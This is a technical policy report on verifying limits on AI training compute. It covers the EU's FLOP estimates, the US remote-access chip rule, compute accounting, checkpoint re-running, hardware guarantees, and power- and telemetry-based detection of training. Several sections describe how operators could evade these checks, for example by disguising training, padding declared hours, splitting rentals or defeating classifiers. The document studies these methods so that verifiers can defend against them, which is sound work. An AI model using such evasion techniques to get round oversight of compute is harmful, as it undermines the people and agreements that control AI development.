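The same calculation gives much lower utilisation for the two smaller Llama 3.1 models. The 70-billion-parameter model took 7.0 million GPU-hours and the 8-billion-parameter model took 1.46 million. If each trained on 15 trillion tokens, they averaged about 25% and 14% of peak respectively. One developer's averages on the same type of chip therefore ranged from about 14% to 34.5%.

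Few newer models have both figures. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the parameters, tokens and compute of 15 models but no GPU-hours. One of its entries helps to check an example in the Commission's guidelines, which describe an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters that was trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

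That total is hard to believe. By the second formula, a model of this size would have needed 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other language model among the Commission's examples. The description resembles Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which *UberWeb* gives 9 trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10²² FLOP. If it is the same model, the Commission's estimate is 12 times too high, and the GPUs averaged about 4% of their peak. Some of the GPU-hours may have gone to other work, such as running a larger model for the small one to learn from. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the Commission's 10²³ threshold, so the choice of formula could affect whether the model counts as general-purpose.

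### How an error in one input affects the total

Both formulas only multiply, so a 10% error in any input changes the total by 10%. When several inputs have independent errors, these partly cancel out:

$$\text{error in } C \approx \sqrt{(\text{error in chip-hours})^2 + (\text{error in peak})^2 + (\text{error in utilisation})^2}$$

If a developer knows the GPU-hours to within 5%, the peak to within 2% and the utilisation to within 20%, the error in the total is about 21%, almost all of it from utilisation. Halving the utilisation error would reduce the total error to about 11%, while halving the error in GPU-hours would hardly change it.

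Using the wrong definition usually does more harm than measuring imprecisely. The table shows some mistakes that are easy to make.

| Mistake | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Leaving 5% of the GPU-hours out of the log | 5% too low |
| Using 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B instead of 15.6 trillion | 4% too low |
| Leaving out attention for the same model | 4–8% too low |
| Assuming 50% utilisation for it instead of 34.5% | 45% too high |
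| Using an H100's 8-bit peak for 16-bit training | Twice the correct figure |
| Using an NVML reading of 97% when the true utilisation is 34.5% | 2.8 times the correct figure |
| Counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model | 31 times the correct figure for Trinity Large |

Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, but each token uses only 13 billion of them. *UberWeb* counts the 13 billion and gets 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 17 trillion tokens. Counting all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission defines *P* as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for "dense" models, in which every token uses all the parameters.

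The 30% margin also leaves a range in which an estimate can't show whether a model is over the 10²⁵ limit. A reported total below about 7.7 × 10²⁴ is safely under the limit, because even a 30% increase wouldn't reach it, and a total above about 1.4 × 10²⁵ is safely over. Between the two, an auditor would need better records than the guidelines require.

### The US limit on capacity

The US rule limits computing power rather than compute used, so it doesn't require anyone to know how busy the chips were. Before the rule, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could rent one abroad. The law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces that option to a 2009 opinion in which BIS held that its export rules didn't cover cloud computing.

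The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies linked to Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company is linked if it or its parent company has its headquarters there. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social networks are exempt. Data centres that already provide this much power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027 according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

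Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 "total processing performance" (TPP). The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines a chip's TPP as

$$\text{TPP} = \text{peak speed in trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

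The peak must be the dense one, and if a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The total for a data centre is the sum over its chips:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758 \text{ H100s}$$

Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. Beam's developers used a 16-bit peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s for the B300, which gives a TPP of at least 36,000, so 334 of those GPUs would reach it.

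In 90 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak, 758 H100s could do

$$758 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is more than Trinity Large needed, but only a sixteenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The cluster would pass the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP in four days and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 13 months. Training in 8-bit numbers at the same percentage of peak would double the FLOP without changing the cluster's TPP, because the US formula gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one. The Commission counts every operation equally, so the total it counts would double.

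The threshold is low by recent standards. The previous administration's global chip rule, which BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, would have allowed each customer 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. *New BIS License Type C75*, a government notice about that allowance, says it is well below the amount needed to train the most advanced models.

A capacity limit is easier to check than a compute limit because an inspector with a list of attested chips can add up their TPP without utilisation readings. But 758 idle H100s count as much as 758 busy ones, and a smaller cluster can train a large model if it runs for long enough. The rule also depends on who the customer is, which chips don't record. It adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing one cluster between two buildings. But a customer that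 rented 700 H100s from each of two unconnected companies would apparently stay below the threshold at both.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

A government verifying a limit on compute use can't rely on the operator's own total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what each chip did. The verifier checks the register, then confirms that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden training run.

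Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100s. Over 90 days they provide 21.6 million GPU-hours, and the operator declares the following:

| Use | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| One large training run | 12.0 million |
| Inference | 5.0 million |
| Experiments | 2.0 million |
| Idle or under repair | 1.0 million |
| Unexplained | 1.6 million |

At 40% of peak throughput, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million GPU-hours on H100s. The quarter's unexplained hours are enough for only 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so such a run couldn't fit in them. But a developer can pause a run and continue it later. If the same gap appeared every quarter, the operator could train a model with 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so the verifier has to carry unexplained hours forward from one quarter to the next.

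A verifier also needs to check the declared hours, because an operator could exaggerate how long a job took and use the extra time for something else. For example, the Llama 3.1 405B job averaged 38% of peak, using NVIDIA's higher count of its arithmetic. If it could have run at 43% throughout, it would have needed 3.9 million fewer GPU-hours, enough for a secret run of 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nothing suggests that Meta hid anything, but a verifier looking only at the totals couldn't tell ordinary delays from a second job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists calculating the best utilisation a given job could achieve as an unsolved research problem.

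The register also has to include every chip. A verifier could start with the manufacturer's list of chips it sold, subtract those the operator returned or destroyed, and send each remaining chip a random number to sign. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so the supply is easier to watch, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

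### Re-running a sample of the work

The verifier can check that a declared job happened by repeating parts of it. During training, the developer would give the verifier hashes of each checkpoint, the program and the training data. This fixes the developer's account before the developer knows which parts the verifier will choose. The verifier later picks intervals between checkpoints at random. For each one, it loads the first checkpoint, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

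As with random audits of chips, checking a small sample can reveal a large fabrication. If the developer invented 5% of the intervals, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The number of samples doesn't depend on the length of the job, so the check takes less compute when the intervals are short. With 10,000 checkpoints, 60 intervals are 0.6% of the job. For Llama 3.1 405B, rerunning them would take 185,000 GPU-hours, or 1,000 H100s for about eight days. The checkpoints also require a lot of storage. The parameters alone are 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so 10,000 copies would take up 8.1 petabytes, and the extra data needed to resume training would multiply that several times. For comparison, Meta's storage system for Llama 3 held 240 petabytes.

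Rounding may make the two results differ slightly even if the developer is honest. The verifier must then allow some difference, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes within it. Deterministic training and identical chips would reduce this problem. A developer might also write a program or choose data specifically to pass the check, and Baker and colleagues list tests for such tricks as another unsolved problem.

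Rerunning a declared job can confirm what it did, and rerunning it on similar chips gives a good estimate of the GPU-hours it needed. This method provides no information about chips that the operator left off the register.

### Signed workload records

The chips could provide the missing evidence. Baker and colleagues propose "hardware-backed workload certificates", which would extend attestation from firmware to the work a chip does. Software that the chip had checked at start-up would log the chip's activity, such as which programs ran and which model and data were in memory. The chip would sign the log, and a verifier could compare it with the operator's declaration. A secure computer could do the comparison and release only the result, so the verifier would never see the model.

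Such a log would be much better evidence than a job label, but it would still need interpreting. A verifier could use a hash to confirm that the same program ran on Monday and Tuesday, but not to learn what the program does. An operator could also disguise a training program as something else. The verifier would therefore have to examine the program itself or rely on other signs of the type of work the chip was doing.

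NVIDIA's GPUs already have secure boot and attestation, and confidential computing can protect the comparison. But no GPU on sale seems to sign a record of its workload. Baker and colleagues also want chip makers to adopt open designs for the security features, because a government may not trust a rival country's chip maker to sign honest records. If existing chips turned out to be insecure, their owners might have to replace them.

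### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Another proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would put the checking in a separate secure processor next to the AI chip. This processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. It is "flexible" because governments could agree on new rules later and load them as software. An enclosure around both chips would destroy the AI chip if someone tried to open the enclosure.

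Baker and colleagues use the same name for devices that copy the data passing between chips. During training, this traffic contains the results that GPUs exchange at every step. A small, secure cluster could recalculate some of those results from the declared program and look for traffic that the program wouldn't produce. Operators could add simple versions of the devices to existing machines, but the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip.

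In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one type of FlexHEG in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Two years later, no such device appears to be in commercial use.

The table compares these proposals with others from Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What already exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Signed workload records | Secure boot, attestation and confidential computing | Signed logs, and a way to interpret disguised programs |
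| Devices that copy traffic between chips | Ordinary network monitoring | Secure devices, and a way to match the traffic with a declared job |
| Power meters, with re-running of declared work | Meters and training software | Tamper-proof enclosures, and a cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Precedents in other fields | Evidence of how well they would work for AI |

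Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that doesn't require reading any code. It limits the connection between small groups of chips, for example groups of 128 that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. A group that generates 100,000 tokens per second at 4 bytes each needs to send only 400 kilobytes per second. The gradients for a model of 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, so sending them once at that speed would take about four days. The group could therefore serve users but would be nearly useless in a larger training run, unless developers found ways to train with far less communication, which researchers are working on.

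### Undeclared chips, trade secrets and cost

The most serious objection is that a perfect account of the known chips doesn't cover the unknown ones. AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips have reached China. If each GPU accounts for 1.8 kilowatts, as in a DGX B300 server, that would be very roughly 830,000 GPUs. Just 10,000 undeclared H100s could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in a month, so a verifier would have to find almost all of the smuggled chips before the accounts could rule out a secret run of that size. The accounts would still be useful for the operators they cover, and larger runs are harder to hide.

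Developers object to re-running jobs because it requires the model, the program and the training data, which are the trade secrets they most want to protect. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust to keep this material safe, though they concede that this would be "a tall order". Confidential computing would help against remote intruders, but attacks such as TEE.fail show that its protection is limited against someone with physical access. Baker and colleagues add that the monitoring could concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. They suggest covering only jobs that use thousands of chips for several months, and requiring more than one party to approve any use of the system for enforcement.

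Nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost, since most of the hardware doesn't exist. The re-running in the Llama example would add less than 1% to the job's GPU-hours. Confidential mode could add much more, since Asad and Grunseid measured a 10–13% slowdown for training on one server. Operators would also have to pay for secure enclosures, storage and the shared cluster.

Restricting chips instead of checking how they are used also costs money. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the US rule on remote access. Baker and colleagues argue that if operators could prove what their chips were doing, governments could permit harmless uses in countries where they now restrict chips altogether. That would give chip makers and cloud companies a commercial reason to help pay for the checks.

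## Telling training from inference by telemetry and power

Without signed workload records, a verifier has to rely on indirect signs to tell whether a cluster is training a model. Training and inference run on the same chips and use much of the same arithmetic, but they draw power in different patterns. In 2026, researchers tested how reliably a verifier could recognise those patterns with sensors ranging from the GPU's own counters to a simulated meter on a data centre's power supply.

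### Why training and inference leave different traces

A training job repeats the same step many thousands of times. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded GPU power ten times a second in 1,788 fine-tuning runs (further training of a finished model). The forward pass appeared as a short burst of high power, and the backward pass as a longer stretch with more variation. Power dropped whenever the program saved a checkpoint.

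In a job on many GPUs, power also falls whenever the chips exchange results. *EasyRider* gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that draws 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 megawatts while communicating. Each step also updates the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this update, so it draws less power than the passes before it. GPU counters can show this cycle in memory activity as well as in power.

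Inference has no backward pass or weight update. Its power draw depends on when users send requests. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) measured the power of an H100 during inference. Power jumped when a request arrived and the GPU processed the prompt, stayed level while it generated the answer, and fell when the answer was complete. Users send requests at irregular times, so the power draw usually has no steady rhythm.

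The difference grows with the number of GPUs. In the *EasyRider* example, each GPU's power changes by 560 watts, and the changes add up to 28 megawatts because they happen together. If the same GPUs changed their power independently, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total swing would be roughly

$$\sqrt{50{,}000} \times 560\ \text{W} \approx 0.13\ \text{MW}$$

Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference doesn't create the repeated site-wide power fluctuations that training does. But a single inference server's power draw can rise and fall in a regular pattern. Wang and colleagues found such a pattern when they kept a fixed number of requests open, because the requests started together and finished at about the same time.

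Rahman and Tajdari point out that training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, another difference that operators can't remove. But a verifier can't use this difference directly without knowing how many tokens the GPU processed.

### Reading the GPU's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine NVML readings once a second: GPU and memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host. They made 1,404 recordings on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of the recordings, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and scientific simulation.

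A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified each 30-second window of the recordings using 166 statistics, including averages, variability and signs of repetition. It classified 98.2% of the windows correctly, catching 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others as training.

The classifier needs the statistics on change over time because averages alone don't reliably distinguish training from inference. Of the 286 inference configurations the researchers tested on one type of H100, 35% had the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training. Processing a long prompt, for example, can load a GPU almost exactly as training does.

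The 98.2% figure is good evidence about the kinds of workload the classifier was trained on. Its accuracy averaged 97.6% on ordinary workloads left out of its training data. The recordings didn't include inference services with many simultaneous users, which are a large part of what data centres run.

The method also requires readings that the monitoring party can trust. A cloud provider can trust them when it monitors a customer who rents a GPU but doesn't control the host. A government monitoring the provider can't trust them unless the chip protects its counters from tampering.

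### Measuring the current from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 instead of using the GPU's counters. The probe senses the cables' magnetic field, which changes with the current. The verifier has to own and guard the probe, but the operator can control all the software on the machine.

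The study used 930 five-second recordings, each taken at about 10 million readings per second. They covered inference and three kinds of training on 17 language models, plus 25 workloads unrelated to AI. On models it hadn't seen, the classifier labeled recordings as inference, training or non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55%. The parameter update was the clearest sign of training.

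Such fast sampling was unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings per second. A bigger limitation is that the inference recordings contained only prompt processing, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier identifies answer generation.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe and GPU to check whether the current matched the operator's declared workload. A program learned the patterns of three permitted activities (processing prompts, generating answers and sitting idle) and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of training workloads.

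Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current and tested the program as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The test included less than half an hour of answer generation, so the false-alarm rate on a busy GPU could be as high as six an hour.

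An alarm from this monitor shows only that the GPU did something undeclared. Ordinary work unrelated to AI kept it in alarm 99.8% of the time. That would be acceptable under an agreement requiring operators to declare everything, but it would make the monitor useless for a cloud provider whose customers can run what they like.

The monitor also depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of the GPU's idle time, which made the mistake obvious. With another faulty reference, it missed all 188 episodes without raising any alarm, so it looked the same as a working monitor with nothing to detect. A verifier can guard against this by supervising the reference recordings and regularly running known training to check that the monitor flags it. The faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of known training, while the working one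 flagged all of it. A single recording session isn't enough either, because a monitor using a reference recorded in about four minutes on one day flagged 29% of ordinary answer generation on other days.

### One meter for a whole site

Fitting a probe to every GPU would take a lot of work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead simulates a single meter, controlled only by the verifier, on a site's power supply. In the simulation, one large job uses 90% of the computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The verifier has to work out whether the large job is training or inference.

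The simulated training job repeats its cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Its power draw follows a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), in which calculation takes up 55–80% of each cycle. The cycle's frequency can drift, for example when a GPU overheats and slows the whole job, so a test for one fixed frequency can stop detecting it.

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a drifting signal. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. Then it looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

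$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{36}\,\max_{\text{paths}}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{36} L_j - \sum_{j=2}^{36} d_j\right)$$

Here *L* measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far the path's frequency stands out in frame *j*, and *d* is the number of 1/16 Hz steps the path moved since the previous frame. A real rhythm scores well because it stays strong and its frequency changes slowly. Random noise also has strong frequencies, but a path has to jump between them, which lowers its score. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

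With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even with the largest drift. When the rhythm drifted by 0.4 hertz, the method detected every run, while a simpler fixed-frequency test detected 23%. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

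These percentages depend on how realistic the simulation is. Published measurements give some support to the model of training, but the researchers wrote the model of inference themselves and haven't compared it with recordings from a real site. They plan tests on real hardware.

### Puzzles for an untrusted GPU

Monfared and colleagues use timed puzzles that require no trust in the host or the GPU. They tested the puzzles on two NVIDIA GPUs, a T4 and an H100, alongside language models of different sizes, and found that larger models slowed the answers more.

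The memory test placed a 60-gigabyte block of random data on the H100. Answers came back more than 350 milliseconds sooner when the block was in the GPU's memory than when it was in the host's. A model with 72 billion parameters left too little room for the block, which was detectable from the delay. The test hardly slowed the other programs, but reserving 60 gigabytes takes away most of the memory that a paying customer might need.

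These experiments show that a verifier can detect a busy GPU that the operator claims is idle, but not that a verifier can tell training from inference, since both fill the memory and compete for the same circuits. Monfared and colleagues also report no rates for missed detections or false alarms.

### Accuracy against disguised training

Four of the studies tested their methods against operators who change a training job to hide it. The table gives the share of training that each method detected. In the first two studies, the classifier was trained on examples of other disguises but not the one in the test. Kimpson's monitor was developed without any examples of training jobs, but that study didn't include the type of disguise that was hardest for the first two to detect.

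| Study | Most disguises | Hardest disguise | Cost of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 92% on average across 20 types | 43% | No figure |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% for three of four types | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra test | Training 28–69% slower |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% for all five types | At least 99.9% | No figure |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 95% in 43 of 46 settings | 27% of five-minute windows | 93% more computation |

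Before Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was given examples of disguised training to learn from, it missed some types almost completely. After it learned from examples of a type, it detected all training of that type. The researchers ran five rounds of disguise and detection, and in the last round the disguiser could study the classifier's inner workings. Up to 94% of the disguised training in that round escaped detection until they retrained the classifier. A real verifier would therefore need to keep its classifier secret and update it often, and it still couldn't be sure that it had seen the operator's latest method.

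An external power meter can help even when the GPU's counters look normal. Rahman and Tajdari compared a desktop computer's counters with readings from a plug-in power meter. Some ways of disguising the workload made the host processor work much harder, which raised the power drawn at the wall by more than 100 watts. The GPU's counters didn't show this increase.

A disguise that lowers speed by 28–69% would stretch a 30-day training run to between about 42 and 98 days. The hardest disguise to detect in the site simulation didn't slow the chips, but the model learned less from the same computation, so the operator would need nearly twice as much. That figure comes from a model with only 30 million parameters, and the effect on a large model could be quite different. A developer with plenty of spare chips might also accept the slowdown or the extra computation.

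### When most alarms are false

A classifier that is right 98% of the time can still produce mostly false alarms if hidden training is rare. Suppose a verifier checks one 30-second window from each of 10,000 jobs, and 100 of the jobs are hidden training. Rahman and Tajdari's rates give

$$100 \times 0.989 \approx 99 \text{ true alarms} \qquad\qquad 9{,}900 \times 0.0306 \approx 303 \text{ false alarms}$$

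Only about a quarter of the 402 alarms are correct. In the study, 97% of alarms were correct, but more than half of the windows came from training. The classifier is equally good in both cases, but the verifier has far more innocent jobs to check.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for half the alarms to be correct, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct. The classifier produces a probability for each window, so the verifier can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, though it will then miss more training. It could also follow each alarm with a more demanding check, such as re-running part of the declared work, since it would have to investigate only 402 jobs instead of 10,000.

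False alarms also add up across many GPUs for the monitor with the current probe. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable on a single GPU, but at that rate 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 an hour.

### What longer observation changes

Watching for longer gives a verifier more evidence, but also more chances for a false alarm. An hour contains 120 windows of 30 seconds. If one flagged window were enough to raise an alarm, and errors occurred at random across windows, about 98% of innocent jobs would trigger an alarm within an hour.

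A better rule is for the verifier to raise an alarm only when at least six of ten consecutive windows look like training. This rule would catch nearly all undisguised training, and random errors would almost never trigger it.

Real errors probably aren't random, however. A rendering job that resembles training in one window may well resemble it in the next. In the extreme case, the same 303 non-training jobs would look like training in every window, and even a year of observation wouldn't correct the error. Rahman and Tajdari give error rates for windows and not for whole jobs, so it isn't clear how often errors repeat within a job. But they found that lengthening the window from 15 seconds to two minutes hardly improved accuracy, which suggests that many of the errors come from the type of work.

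Kimpson and colleagues tested a rule that combines a whole day of five-minute windows. For each window, it calculates *p*, the share of innocent windows with a score at least as high, and converts it into a factor:

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

A suspicious window with *p* = 0.01 has a factor of 5, and an ordinary one with *p* = 0.5 has a factor of about 0.7. The rule multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five windows in a row with *p* = 0.01 would trigger it. An innocent site's factors average 1, so if the windows are independent, the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000.

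This rule made the hardest disguise much less effective. It caught 44% of those runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days. If the same rates applied to the 10,000 jobs above, there would be 87 true alarms and about 15 false ones. But 25 of the 200 disguised runs gave such weak signals that the rule wouldn't catch them however long the verifier watched. At a real site, false alarms might also cluster, for example if some equipment hums at a similar frequency for weeks.

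### The amount of hidden work

Power is a weaker guide to how much computing a chip did than to what kind. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the starting point is that

$$\text{energy} = \text{energy per operation} \times \text{operations} + \text{overhead}$$

The verifier measures only the total energy. Energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. If it could be anywhere between 1 and 2 picojoules, the same energy reading could correspond to twice as many operations at the low end of that range as at the high end.

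From measurements on A100s, the researchers calculated the maximum amount of undeclared work that a power reading might fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's maximum throughput in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because other formats are faster. One operating schedule they tested could hide at least 41%. Under the strictest conditions, which included re-running the declared work to measure its energy use, the limit fell to 5.9%.

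Even a 5.9% uncertainty is a lot of computation on a large cluster. For 10,000 H100s over 90 days, it would be about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, a run at the EU's 10²⁵ threshold could fit within the uncertainty in about 200 days. This is a rough illustration, since the H100's limit may differ from the A100's.

### New chips and larger clusters

Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on new chips by leaving each GPU model out of the training data in turn. Accuracy on undisguised work was above 99% for all nine models. The training data had to be varied, because a classifier trained on only one consumer GPU was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. All nine GPUs came from NVIDIA, so the test gives little evidence about accuracy on TPUs or Trainium.

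Classifiers are less accurate on new kinds of work. Kimpson tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings from the same model of GPU. One caught the hidden training but also labelled all the ordinary prompt processing as training. The other made few such mistakes but missed one of the hidden training runs. Differences in recording settings may explain some of these errors, but a verifier would face such differences too.

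Power smoothing, such as the feature NVIDIA built into the GB200, or energy storage in the rack or building could also hide the rhythm unintentionally. A verifier could respond by placing its meter between the storage and the chips.

The largest gap is scale. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at once, and the two studies with current probes used one. The site simulation covers a larger system but searches for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* cites measurements of H100 jobs whose power swings repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. Meta's steps on about 98,000 GPUs took 20 seconds, and a job on about 4,000 GPUs took 4 seconds per step. Both are too slow for the simulated search, whose 16-second frames are shorter than one of Meta's steps. Shorter cycles within each step might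 still be visible, and the verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames. The oscillation that Dominion recorded from a data centre, at 0.4 cycles per second, falls within the simulation's search range.

### Mixed workloads

Large sites often train one model while serving others. In the simulation, the tracker still found training that used only 20% of the site's AI computing power, because the simulated inference on the other chips didn't produce a competing rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues warn that real inference could produce a cycle like that of training if a site processes large batches of stored requests or runs a group of servers only for prompts.

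Verification is harder when some training is permitted. If a company may fine-tune small models but not train large ones, detecting a training rhythm doesn't show that it broke the rule. The verifier would also need to know how many chips took part and for how long, so it would again face the problem of estimating the amount of work from power.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. The model writes answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) divides each round into generating answers, calculating the probability the model assigned to them, training, and copying the new parameters to the GPUs that generate answers. Only the training phase includes a backward pass.

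*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured this process for the Olmo 3 models. Some GPUs only generated answers, which the paper describes as functionally identical to large-scale inference, and drew about 600 watts each. The GPUs that did the training averaged 130–220 watts because they spent about 75% of the time waiting for answers. For the larger reasoning model, generating answers used 87% of the energy in the final stages of training.

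A classifier that checks one GPU at a time could therefore label most of such a job as inference and much of the rest as idle. A site meter might not show a steady rhythm either, since the two groups of GPUs worked independently and the answers varied in length. None of the five experiments reports a test on reinforcement learning.

The final stages of training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model took about 97,000 GPU-hours, compared with 1.1 million for earlier training, so a verifier could have missed the final stages and still detected most of the work. It would miss a larger share if the developer did more reinforcement learning or started from a model someone else had trained. Network monitoring might help, because the training GPUs have to keep sending new parameters to the GPUs that generate answers, whereas an ordinary inference service can use the same parameters for weeks.
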